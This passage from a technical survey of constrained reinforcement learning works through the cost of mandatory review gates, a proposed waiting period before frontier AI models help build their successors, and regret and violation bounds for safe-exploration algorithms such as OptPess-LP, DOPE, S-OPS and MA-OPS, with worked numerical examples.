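(1 − γ^D) × V_max ≤ price ≤ (1 − γ^(nD)) × V_max

The upper bound again comes from keeping the old policy, and the lower bound holds because the gate delays every reward by at least D steps. With γ = 0.99, ten-step reviews and three gates, the price is between 9.6% and 26% of V_max, depending on how well the agent can batch its work.

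Without discounting, the effect of delay depends on the horizon. A ten-step review takes up a fifth of a 50-step episode. A single review does not change the long-run average reward, but a review in every cycle slows the whole process. If each cycle has L steps of work followed by D steps of waiting, the agent collects reward at only L/(L + D) of its former rate, unless it can do something useful while it waits.

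### A wait before new AI models help build the next

The early models of scheduled checks and overrides came from robotics. In late 2026, forecasters of AI progress began to estimate the effect of a much larger checkpoint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation on frontier AI, including a speed limit on using AI models to improve their successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause in AI development. According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could extend the period substantially. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic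 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic itself would start with 14 days.

In MDP terms, the proposal replaces the direct transition from "model trained" to "model helps build the next one" with a waiting state between the two. How much this slows development depends on the length of a development cycle, which the proposal doesn't specify. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs 180 days of work for each generation and can do nothing during the wait. A 60-day wait would leave 180/240, or 75%, of the original pace. A 90-day wait would leave 67%, and a 14-day wait 93%. If each generation instead needed 90 days of work, a 60-day wait would leave 60%.

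In practice developers can do a good deal of research during the wait, using the best model that has already finished its own wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a simulation of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, or about two waits, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. If developers had been idle during every 60-day wait, the delay over six generations of models would have been 360 days.

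Lifland reports similar results from the same group's modelling. A 60-to-90-day wait postpones the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions and rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the same modelling, Anthropic's decision to postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks causes a median delay of only two to three days, because the rest of the research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

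A stricter gate could block the other route, but it would encourage batching. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considers whether the wait should also stop developers from training the next version of a model, which would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. annawang prefers to block only internal use other than safety testing, with a wait that starts at ten days and might rise to 90. Developers could then keep training, so they would lose less time and have less reason to hold versions back.

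### When the price is negative

Amodei sees the delay as the purpose of the rule, which he compares to a control rod in a reactor. On this view, the gate should bring a benefit that the developer's own reward does not include, so a price calculated from that reward alone excludes that benefit.

Since a pure restriction can never raise the optimum, the price can be negative only if the gate changes what can happen, or if the operator measures value differently from the agent. The review example can show the second case. The rewards of 10 and 7 leave out the harm from incidents. If each incident does harm h, acting directly is really worth 10 − 0.10h and submitting is worth 7 − 0.02h. Relative to an agent that maximises the stated reward, mandatory review then has a price of

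3 − 0.08h

This price is negative when h exceeds 37.5, the break-even harm already given by the multiplier. With h = 100, an agent that acts directly produces a net value of 0 and mandatory review produces 5, so the price is −5. The budget of 0.05 also has a negative price, −3.125, but it gains less because it allows more incidents. Mandatory review helps here because the agent's reward does not fully count the harm. If the reward had counted the harm at 100, the agent would have submitted every job for review anyway, and the price of making review mandatory would have been zero.

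A review that corrects mistakes can have a negative price even when the reward is complete. Suppose a report is worth 10 if it is right and nothing if it contains an error, and the agent makes an error 20% of the time. Without review, the report is worth 8 on average. Adding a reviewer who finds and fixes three quarters of the errors raises this to 9.5. Subtracting 1 for the review leaves a net value of 8.5, so the price is −0.5. The gated process can produce outcomes that no policy could reach before, so V_max is no longer an upper bound on the agent's value.

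The lower bound on the price then fails, but the upper bound survives in a new form. If each check adds b to the value on average while the agent keeps its old policy,

price ≤ (c − b) × N(π_old)

In the report example, b is 1.5 and c is 1, which again gives −0.5. The value of b depends on the reviewer, who may also reject good work or tire as the queue grows, and it must account for any delay. If the same review took ten steps with a discount factor of 0.99, the corrected report would be worth about 8.6 instead of 9.5, and after subtracting c the operator would be 0.4 worse off than with no review.

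## Regret bounds when some violations are allowed

An operator who knows the model can compute the best policy within the limit and loses only the reward that the limit rules out. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs has to estimate them from its own episodes, and it often finds out that a policy exceeds the limit by running it. In the review example, the agent has to act directly to learn that doing so causes an incident 10% of the time. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, note that no agent can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless it has further assumptions to rely on, such as a baseline policy already known to be safe.

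Theorems about such agents bound both regret and violation, because either is easy to control alone. An agent that always acts directly has negative regret, and one that always submits has zero violation, but in each case the other total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. The aim is an algorithm whose regret and violation both grow more slowly than K.

### Optimism and the linear program

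Efroni and colleagues proved pairs of bounds for several algorithms in 2020, and most later work builds on these results. They assume finitely many states and actions, transition probabilities that stay the same across episodes, and the same starting state in every episode. They also assume that the agent observes the reward and every cost at each step. This last assumption fails if, for example, an incident is discovered only months later.

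Their first algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For each combination of step, state and action, count the visits so far and average the observed rewards, costs and next states.
2. Put a confidence interval around each average, with a width that shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits.
3. Search over all policies and all models inside the intervals for the combination with the highest value that meets the limit.
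4. Play that policy for one episode.

This approach is called optimism because the agent plans with the most favourable model consistent with the data, taking rewards from the top of their intervals and costs from the bottom. With high probability, the true model lies inside the intervals, so the best feasible policy remains among the candidates and the predicted value is at least V_τ. A policy can earn much less than predicted only if it visits state-action pairs with wide intervals, and those visits narrow the intervals.

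The search in step 3 is still a linear program, although the agent now chooses the transition probabilities as well as the policy. Its variables are the expected numbers of visits to each state-action pair that lead to each next state, so the intervals for the transition probabilities become linear inequalities. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the program has 5 million variables, compared with 50,000 for a known model. Efroni and colleagues also give a version that uses the average transition probabilities and adds a bonus for rarely visited pairs. This brings the program back to 50,000 variables, but the part of the bound that doesn't depend on K becomes much larger.

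Optimism about costs also causes the violations. Suppose that after k episodes the review agent has exact estimates of both incident probabilities but still allows for an error of 1/√k in each. After 2,500 episodes the allowance is 0.02, so the agent plans as if acting directly caused 0.08 incidents and review caused none. It concludes that it can act directly 62.5% of the time, which makes its true incident rate 0.07, or 0.02 above the limit. In the first 400 episodes the agent always acts directly and exceeds the limit by 0.05. After that, the excess equals the allowance. The total violation is about 180 after 10,000 episodes and about 1,980 after a million. It grows only elevenfold over a hundredfold increase in episodes because the sum of 1/√k over K episodes grows like 2√K.

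For the general problem, Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the positive regret and the positive violation are at most of order

√(S × N × H⁴ × K)

plus a term that does not grow with K, leaving out logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, H the number of steps, and N the largest number of next states that can follow any one state-action pair. The number of actions, A, appears only in the term that doesn't grow. A factor of √A seems to be missing from the main term, because with one state and one step the agent is simply choosing among A actions of unknown quality, and no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(AK) for that problem.

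The bound is informative only after many episodes. Costs are at most 1 per step, so violation cannot exceed H per episode. With 100 states, 50 steps per episode and at most 5 next states, the formula falls below this trivial maximum only after 1.25 million episodes, even if we leave out the missing factor, the constants and the logarithms.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier together

Solving a linear program before every episode is slow when there are many states, so most practical algorithms for safe reinforcement learning use the Lagrange multiplier instead. Efroni and colleagues analysed a primal-dual method of this kind, which adjusts the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier λ (the dual variable) slightly after each episode.

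The agent first evaluates its current policy with optimistic estimates. For each state and action it computes Q(s, a), the expected total of r − λc from that point to the end of the episode. Since λ is fixed during this calculation, dynamic programming is enough. The agent then changes its action probabilities in proportion to

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) × exp(η × Q(s, a))

where η is a small step size. If acting directly is worth 1 more than submitting and η is 0.1, the odds of acting directly rise by about 10.5%. The multiplier moves according to the estimated excess cost:

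λ_new = λ + η' × (C(π) − τ)

with its own step size η'. The method keeps λ between zero and a cap. The cap must be at least as large as the true multiplier, and the usual way to guarantee this is to assume Slater's condition, under which some policy satisfies every limit with slack.

The resulting bounds are again of order √K. With a single limit and a cap of Λ on the multiplier, the regret bound has an extra term of order H²(1 + Λ)√K, so a problem with a small Slater margin can have a much weaker bound. These bounds apply only to signed regret and signed violation, while those for the linear program apply to the positive versions. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a primal-dual method could achieve the stronger bounds.

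### What signed violation can hide

Suppose the agent can also decline a job, which causes no incidents, and that it alternates between declining and acting directly, which has an incident rate of 0.10. Under a limit of 0.05, each episode of acting directly adds 0.05 to the signed violation and each declined job subtracts 0.05. After 10,000 episodes the signed violation is zero, but the positive violation, which counts only the episodes above the limit, is 5,000 × 0.05 = 250.

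An agent with an incident rate of exactly 0.05 in every episode has a positive violation of zero, but it causes the same expected total of 500 incidents as the alternating agent. The signed measure is adequate if the operator cares only about total incidents. The positive measure matters when the limit applies to each episode, for example because each episode involves a different patient. Half the patients of the alternating agent would face twice the permitted risk. The positive measure also matters when training ends, because the operator may deploy whichever policy the agent used last.

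A bound on positive violation also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes. If positive violation totals at most 2,000 over a million episodes, then no more than 40,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.05 or more. Müller and colleagues point out that a bound on signed violation does not limit this number.

### Why primal-dual methods oscillate

Primal-dual methods tend to produce this alternation. In the simplest case, a dual method, the agent switches at once to the best policy for the current λ. In the review example with known probabilities, it acts directly whenever λ is below 37.5 and submits everything whenever λ is above. Acting directly exceeds the limit by 0.05, which raises λ, and submitting leaves a slack of 0.03, which lowers it. For λ to stay near 37.5, the agent must act directly in three of every eight episodes.

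On average this matches the optimal policy, but the agent never plays that policy. Every episode is either unsafe or more cautious than it needs to be. Over 10,000 episodes, the positive violation is 187.5 and the positive regret is about 7,030, while the signed totals stay close to zero. A smaller step size for λ doesn't help, because λ still crosses 37.5 and the agent still switches between the two actions.

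A primal-dual method changes the policy gradually, but it overshoots. While λ is below 37.5, the odds of acting directly keep growing. When λ reaches 37.5, the agent still acts directly most of the time, so λ keeps rising until the policy swings well past the optimum in the other direction.

Müller and colleagues observed these oscillations in simulations of a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, in which the reward conflicted with the constraint. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A larger step size made the oscillations faster, but no step size made them smaller.

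### Damping the oscillations

Their remedy adds two terms to the Lagrangian, both with a small weight w. One rewards the policy for its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. The best policy then changes smoothly as λ changes, instead of jumping at 37.5. The other term pulls λ towards zero, so the update becomes

λ_new = (1 − ηw) × λ + η × (C(π) − τ)

With both terms, the combined problem has a single solution, and the policy and multiplier move towards it instead of circling it.

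That solution is slightly wrong for the original problem. When λ stops changing, the update gives C(π) − τ = wλ, so the policy exceeds the limit by wλ. In the review example, a weight of 0.0001 leaves an excess of about 0.004 in every episode. The weight must therefore shrink as K grows, but a smaller weight damps the oscillations less and requires a smaller step size. This trade-off weakens the guarantee. Müller and colleagues prove that positive regret and positive violation both grow no faster than K^0.93. This is the first bound for a primal-dual method that is below order K without letting errors cancel.

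The exponent is 13/14 before rounding, so the average violation per episode falls like K^(−1/14). Halving that average takes about 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times under a √K bound. In the simulations, the damped method did much better, settling on a policy that was close to optimal and safe. But Müller and colleagues chose its settings by experiment, because the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the settings from their theorem.

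### A penalty that switches on and off

*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) brought both bounds down to order √K without damping. Its algorithm sets λ to zero if the optimistic estimate of the policy's cost is within the limit, and to (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the Slater margin. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the true multiplier is at most H/ρ, so the penalty for a violation always exceeds the reward gained from it.

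This is in effect a penalty on the excess alone, at a rate above the true multiplier. At a rate of 100 in the review example, an episode of acting directly falls short of the optimum by 3.125 and an episode of submitting by 1.125, so one cannot offset the other. If the total shortfall grows only like √K, the positive regret and positive violation do too. With a fixed multiplier of 37.5, neither kind of episode falls short.

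The switching creates a difficulty for the policy update, because the penalised reward can change abruptly from one episode to the next. Stradi and colleagues therefore use an existing learning algorithm for MDPs whose losses may change arbitrarily. They also show that errors in the estimated costs and transitions add only terms of order √K. For m limits, their bounds are

positive regret: (H³m/ρ) × S × √(AK)

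positive violation: H³m × S × √(AK)

again without logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with K. Here S counts a separate copy of each state for every step. The violation bound doesn't depend on ρ, but the regret bound does. In the review example, 1/ρ is about 33.

The algorithm needs ρ as an input, which an agent that hasn't learned the model is unlikely to have. An operator can use a lower estimate, but this makes the penalty larger and the regret bound weaker. An overestimate may make the penalty too small for the proof to hold. The theorem also concerns totals over all episodes, so it doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good.

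### A margin that shrinks over time

In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) returned to damping and added a safety margin. In episode k, their algorithm, FlexDOME, uses the limit τ − δ_k instead of τ. The margin δ_k and the damping weight both shrink roughly like k^(−1/6).

Earlier algorithms had used margins to control signed violation. Slack in one episode can offset an excess in another under that measure, so the margins only need to add up to at least the total error. Positive violation doesn't allow this offsetting, so Zuo and colleagues split the possible excess in each episode into its sources, including the estimation error and the wλ from the damping, and set a margin for each that shrinks no faster than the error it has to cover. After an initial period, the margins cover the whole excess in every episode and the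 positive violation stops growing. Their bound on it is constant in K apart from logarithmic factors.

The margin lowers the agent's reward. If δ_k were 0.03 × k^(−1/6) in the review example, it would still be 0.003 after a million episodes, and the agent would be losing about 0.11 in reward per episode. Its total loss over the million episodes would be about 135,000. The sum of k^(−1/6) over K episodes grows like K^(5/6), the same order as the regret bound.

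| Method | Positive regret | Positive violation | Episodes needed to halve the average regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program (Efroni and colleagues) | √K | √K | 4 times as many |
| Damping (Müller and colleagues) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | 16,000 times as many |
| Switching penalty (Stradi and colleagues) | √K | √K | 4 times as many |
| Damping and margin (Zuo and colleagues) | K^(5/6) | Nearly constant | 64 times as many |

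A violation that is constant in K can still be very large. In the initial period, the margin may be so large that no policy meets the tightened limit, and the proof then uses the largest possible violation, H, for every episode. This period lasts on the order of (H³B)³ episodes, times a logarithmic factor, where B depends on the numbers of states, actions, steps and limits. With five steps, H⁹ alone is about 2 million, so an operator who plans to run 100,000 episodes may get no useful guarantee from the theorem.

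The experiments show much less violation, but Zuo and colleagues ran them with the theoretical margin multiplied by 10^(−5), because the original was far too conservative. In random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps, FlexDOME kept the violation in each episode close to zero, while the standard primal-dual method and a more recent damped one continued to accumulate violations. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than the other damped method. These results suggest that a small margin works well in practice, although the theorem doesn't cover the margin used in the experiments.

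Another advantage of damping over the switching penalty is that the policy itself converges. Zuo and colleagues prove that, with suitable fixed settings, the current policy is within order ε of the best value and has no violation after on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, up to a logarithmic factor. Without such a result, the usual way to use a primal-dual method's average guarantee is to pick one of the training policies at random. For the oscillating review agent, this means a three in eight chance of deploying a policy that always acts directly.

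### Learning without resets

Restarting at each episode limits how long a mistake can last. Many systems, such as communication networks, run continuously, and their operators care about long-run averages. Regret is then the difference between T times the best long-run average reward achievable within the constraint limit and the reward earned over T steps.

An algorithm's guarantees depend on how the states connect. The easiest models are ergodic, which roughly means that every policy keeps returning to every state. In these models, efficient algorithms achieve regret and violation of order √T. Weakly communicating models are more general, requiring only that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, apart from states that no policy can keep visiting. These models still exclude damage that the agent can never undo.

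In such models, the linear program allows some visit frequencies that no stationary policy achieves. For example, it allows a robot that works in two warehouses joined by a corridor to spend half its time in each warehouse and none in the corridor. No stationary policy does this, but the robot can come arbitrarily close by switching warehouses rarely enough. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, show that the only unachievable solutions are of this kind, on the boundary of the program's feasible set, and that its corners are all achievable. The program therefore still gives the right optimal value, and strong duality holds even though the set of achievable visit frequencies may not be convex. They use this to prove regret and violation bounds of order T^(2/3) for an efficient primal-dual algorithm in models where rewards, costs and transition probabilities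 are linear in known features. The best earlier bound for an efficient method in these linear models was of order T^(3/4), although an efficient method that treats each state separately had already reached T^(2/3).

The changing multiplier λ is the obstacle to a √T regret bound. Algorithms for this setting usually divide the run into artificial episodes of H steps and plan for one at a time. Each change in λ changes the reward the agent is planning for, and therefore all its value estimates. If λ changes once per episode, the analysis produces an error of order √(HT). With a million steps and episodes of 1,000 steps, this is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

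Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid the problem by removing the multiplier. They add to the state a running tally z of how far the total cost so far is above or below its allowance. The reward at each step becomes

r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z')

where z' is the tally after the step. The function Φ is zero while the tally is at or below zero, then curves upwards, and becomes a straight line once the tally exceeds √T. Its slope acts as the penalty rate for further cost. With 10,000 steps, for example, the rate is zero when the agent is within its allowance, reaches half its maximum at 50 units over, and stays at the maximum beyond 100 units.

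The penalty rate now depends on the state, so the reward function never changes and the agent can use methods for ordinary MDPs. The agent can compute the tally from costs it already knows, so it has nothing extra to learn about it. Over the run, the added terms cancel except for the last, so the total adjusted reward equals the total reward minus Φ of the final tally. A bound on regret in the enlarged problem therefore limits both the original regret and the final tally, and both are of order √T. The resulting algorithm was the first efficient one with bounds of that order for weakly communicating models with finitely many states.

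The violation in this result is signed, so staying under the limit at some times offsets exceeding it at others, and the design makes use of this. An agent that has built up a surplus incurs no penalty for incidents until it has used the surplus up. This is reasonable for a limit on average power consumption, but under a limit on accidents, a long safe period could allow a run of dangerous behaviour.

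The assumptions are also stronger than in the episodic results. The agent must know the rewards and costs in advance and learn only the transition probabilities. It must also know the Slater margin and two numbers describing how much the starting state can affect the optimal policy's total reward and cost. Some stationary policy must be optimal and have the same average reward and cost from every starting state. "Efficient" here means that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the number of operations grows like S²A × T^(5/2). With ten states, two actions and 32,000 steps, the length of the runs in the paper's experiments, that is about 4 × 10^13 operations. In those experiments, the algorithm's regret and violation both grew more slowly than T and were lower than for the primal-dual method with the T^(2/3) bound.

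### Too many states to count

The bounds with an explicit S become useless when the state includes camera images or text, because the agent will rarely see the same state twice. It needs to apply what it learns in one state to others. The most common assumption is that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of each state-action pair. The agent then has to learn about d features instead of every pair separately.

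Liu and colleagues show that features can reduce the number of samples an agent needs when it can query a simulator. If small violations are acceptable, their algorithm needs on the order of d²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples to come within ε of the optimum, compared with SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) when the agent treats each state-action pair separately. With a million states, ten actions, 50 features and γ = 0.99, the first bound is 40 times smaller. The simulator also removes the danger of unsafe exploration. But the algorithm returns a random choice among its training policies, so an individual policy may be unsafe even if the mixture is not.

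Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, address both points. Their agent learns from real episodes, and the guarantee applies to the final policy. They keep the damping of Müller and colleagues but estimate the value of actions directly from the features, without modeling the transitions. The policy's action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of a second set of features. This keeps the policy compact, whereas the exact update would require storing every past value estimate. The number of episodes needed depends on the dimension of the features instead of the number of states.

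When there are few states, a sharper analysis also lets Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε^14 to order 1/ε^6. Halving the error then takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000 times as many. In a test on an artificial problem with linear features, the damped method settled down while the undamped one kept oscillating.

The guarantee can fail if incidents depend on something the features leave out. The agent's estimate of the expected cost can then stay wrong however much data it collects, and the policy it settles on may exceed the limit permanently.

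Most of these results also assume that the average rewards stay the same from one episode to the next. Strong duality then implies that a policy can earn more than V_τ only by exceeding the limit, and that it gains at most λ per unit of excess. A proof can therefore start from a bound on regret and violation combined and split it into separate bounds on each. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) explains why this argument fails if rewards change between episodes. The bound on the gain then holds only relative to the best feasible policy for each episode's own rewards, so the proof would have to compare the agent with a different policy in each episode. The paper uses a different argument to bound both regret and violation in this setting.

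## Regret bounds when no violation is allowed

An agent that is optimistic about costs tends to exceed the limit until its estimates become accurate. If even one such episode is unacceptable, the agent can instead start from a baseline policy that it knows to be safe and assume the worst about costs it has not measured. It can then learn the best policy without ever exceeding the limit. This caution increases regret by an amount that depends on how far the baseline's cost is below the limit.

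### What zero violation means

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, require that

C(π_k) ≤ τ in every episode k, with probability at least 1 − δ

where the designer chooses the small number δ in advance. The probability covers the whole run. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the agent's policies ever exceeds the limit, but the theorem doesn't say how large the excess would be in that case.

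The requirement limits expected cost, so a policy with zero violation can still cause incidents. The limit applies to the policy as a whole, including its randomisation. Zuo and Stradi point out that some research on bandits (problems with a single state and a single step) requires each action to be within the limit. Under that rule, the review agent could never act directly, because acting directly exceeds the limit on its own.

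### OptPess-LP: pessimistic costs and optimistic rewards

Efroni and colleagues' agent takes each cost from the bottom of its confidence interval, whereas a pessimistic agent takes it from the top. If the true costs lie inside the intervals, any policy that meets the limit with the higher costs also meets it with the true ones. But in the first episodes the intervals are so wide that no policy meets the limit with the higher costs, and the pessimistic agent has to use its baseline policy.

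The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OptPess-LP, repeats these steps in every episode:

1. For each combination of step, state and action, average the observed rewards, costs and next states, and compute an error allowance of √(Z/n). Here n is the number of visits, and Z is a logarithm that grows slowly with the number of episodes and with 1/δ.
2. Raise each estimated cost by (1 + HS) times the allowance.
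3. Calculate the baseline's expected cost using the raised costs. If it is not below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit, play the baseline.
4. Otherwise, raise each estimated reward as well, by a larger multiple of the allowance. Then use a linear program to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is within the limit, and play it.

In step 2's factor, the 1 covers error in the estimated cost of the action itself. The HS covers error in the estimated transition probabilities, since the probability of each of the S next states may be off by the full allowance, and ending up in the wrong state can increase the cost over the rest of the episode by up to H.

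The bonus in step 4 is necessary because the best policy may fail the pessimistic test, and the agent would then have no reason to gather the data that could clear it. Suppose the raised costs put the best policy x above the limit and the baseline s below it. A lottery that picks the baseline with probability x/(x + s) just passes. The lottery loses at most H × x/(x + s) in reward, because no episode is worth more than H. It collects the best policy's bonus with probability s/(x + s), so the bonus makes up for the loss if it totals at least

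H × x/s

over an episode. The reward bonus therefore has to be about H/s times as large as the cost allowance. The midpoint rule in step 3 ensures that s is at least half the initial margin d, which is where the 1/d in the regret bound comes from. With a small margin, the agent needs huge bonuses, and these keep it trying policies that turn out to be poor.

In the review example, with a million episodes and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, OptPess-LP submits every job for about the first 360,000 episodes and loses about 405,000 in reward. This baseline phase lasts until the raised cost of always submitting, about 0.02 + 9/√n, falls below 0.035. Because the agent has still never acted directly, its raised cost for that action is 9 expected incidents, although an action can cause at most one. It can therefore act directly in only about one episode in 600 at first. Reducing δ to 0.0005 lengthens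 the baseline phase to only about 440,000 episodes, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

### DOPE and DOPE+

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reduces this excess caution by using narrower intervals for the probabilities of rare transitions, since estimates of small probabilities have smaller errors. For example, suppose an action leads to 100 equally likely next states. Each has a probability of 0.01, which the agent can estimate to within roughly 0.1/√n after n tries. The errors add up to about 10/√n, whereas OptPess-LP allows for 100/√n.

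DOPE is optimistic in two ways. It gives a bonus for uncertain rewards, and it lets the agent plan with the most favourable transition probabilities inside the intervals. The second could make an unsafe policy look safe, so the raised costs include a margin that covers the largest possible difference between the chosen model and the true one. Any policy that stays within the limit under the chosen model then also does so under the true one.

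In one experiment by Bura and colleagues, the agent streamed media to a device. At each of ten steps it chose a fast service, which delivered a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, with probability 0.1. It had to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. Both safe algorithms, DOPE and OptPess-LP, were given a baseline that used only a fifth of this limit, and neither exceeded the limit. DOPE's regret soon slowed to √K growth, while OptPess-LP had explored so little that its regret was still growing in proportion to K. Efroni and colleagues' optimistic algorithm learned fastest but violated the limit substantially. Less cautious baselines lowered DOPE's regret slightly.

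*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces DOPE+, an algorithm that tightens the cost allowance again. The variances at the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole episode's cost, which is at most of order H² because that cost lies between 0 and H. DOPE allows for a larger total because it assumes that a wrong transition at any step could change the rest of the episode's cost by H, which gives a variance of H × H² = H³ over H steps. Using the smaller total reduces the regret bound by a factor of √H, or about 7 for a 50-step episode.

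The table compares the three algorithms, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column is for 100 states, 10 actions, 50 steps and an initial margin of 5.

| Algorithm | Main regret term | Bound on baseline-only episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/d | H⁴S³A/min(d, d²) | 12.5 trillion |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/d | H⁴S²A/d² | 25 billion |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 × S√(AK)/d | H³S²A/d² | 500 million |

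OptPess-LP stops using the baseline policy as soon as its estimates allow, while the other two algorithms run it for a number of episodes fixed in advance. Even the shortest of these baseline phases is impractical for most real systems.

Yu and colleagues also found a minor flaw in DOPE. Its proof requires that the cost allowance never grow as data comes in, but the original formula let it grow, so they replaced the formula with one that doesn't. In their own test, on a problem with three states and 30-step episodes, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither exceeded the limit. The allowance in the theorem contains a term of at least 10,000 × H²S²/n, which is more than 400 per step here even after 200,000 visits. No plan could meet the limit with an allowance that large, so the experiment presumably used a smaller one.

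If the initial margin is of order H, the DOPE+ bound is within a factor of about √S of the best possible bound for unconstrained problems. In theory, then, safe exploration with such a margin can have nearly as little regret as ordinary exploration once the early phase is over.

### S-OPS: mixing each new policy with the baseline

An agent can explore from the first episode if it uses what it already knows about the baseline instead of estimating the baseline's cost again. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) presents S-OPS, an algorithm that does this and also allows the rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes.

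In each episode, S-OPS chooses a candidate policy that would meet the limit if costs were as low as the data allow. It then calculates a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost. If this is above the limit, the agent tosses a biased coin before the episode and follows either the baseline or the candidate until the end. The probability of the baseline is

weight = (estimated cost − τ) / (estimated cost − baseline cost)

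This is the weight at which the average of the two costs equals the limit. The candidate's true cost is no higher than the estimate, so the true average is within the limit. With several limits, the agent uses the largest weight that any of them requires.

In the review example, the baseline always submits, with 0.02 expected incidents. Suppose the candidate always acts directly:

| Estimated incidents, direct | Weight on baseline | True expected incidents | Reward |
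|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.022 | 7.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.025 | 7.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.033 | 7.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.050 | 8.125 |

The first row shows the worst possible case, which S-OPS assumes in the first episode. The agent still follows the candidate about once in 33 episodes, compared with once in 600 under OptPess-LP after its long baseline phase. As data accumulates, the estimate falls towards the true value of 0.10, and the mixture becomes the optimal policy.

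The safety guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss. When the toss selects the candidate, the agent follows a policy it has not shown to be safe, so the guarantee does not protect anyone affected by that episode.

The original analysis bounded regret by order √K/d² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi showed that the same algorithm achieves order √K/d. Their argument starts by rearranging the mixing rule:

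weight × (τ − baseline cost) = (1 − weight) × (estimated cost − τ)

The left side measures how much the agent relies on the baseline. The right side is the candidate's estimated excess multiplied by the probability of running the candidate. A large excess comes from uncertainty, and running the candidate reduces it, so the right side adds up to only order √K over the run. Dividing by the slack d gives √K/d. The earlier proof bounded the two factors on the right separately, which added another factor of 1/d.

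### MA-OPS: finding a better baseline first

In the review example, an agent with only a loose bound on the cost of review has an initial margin d of 0.01, although the Slater margin ρ is 0.03. Zuo and Stradi therefore designed MA-OPS, which first searches for a policy with more slack and then runs S-OPS with that policy as its baseline.

The search uses two estimates. The optimistic estimate is the largest slack that any policy could have, given the data, and it comes with a policy that might achieve it. The pessimistic estimate is the slack that this policy certainly has. The search ends if the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, because the agent then has a baseline with a known margin of at least ρ/2. It also ends if d is already that large. Otherwise the agent runs the policy, mixed with the original baseline by the same rule as in S-OPS, and updates its estimates.

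In the review example, the search could return the policy the agent started with. Suppose the agent has established that review is the safer action and has estimated its incident probability as 0.02, give or take 0.01. The optimistic slack is then 0.04 and the pessimistic slack 0.02, so the search ends. The baseline is still "always submit", but its known margin has doubled.

Leaving out logarithms and the factors for states, actions and steps, the search takes at most order 1/(dρ) episodes, and the total regret is of order

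√K/ρ + 1/(dρ)

The initial margin now affects only a term that does not grow with K. For d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.03, with all constants left out as well, the terms are:

| Episodes | √K/ρ | 1/(dρ) | MA-OPS total | S-OPS, √K/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 6,667 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 33,333 | 3,333 | 36,667 | 100,000 |

Under these formulas, the search becomes worthwhile after 1/(ρ − d)² episodes, which is 2,500 here. The figures show how the bounds scale and do not predict actual losses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and one step per episode, regret over 10,000 episodes can't exceed 10,000, so even modest constant factors would make both bounds in the first row uninformative.

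### Why no safe algorithm can do better

Zuo and Stradi also proved a lower bound of the same form, √K/ρ + 1/(dρ). It applies to any algorithm that stays within the limit with high probability on every problem with the given margins. For each term, they constructed two problems that look alike to the agent but require different behaviour. Each problem has one state, one step, a limit of 0.5 and three actions, one of which is the baseline with an expected cost of 0.5 − d.

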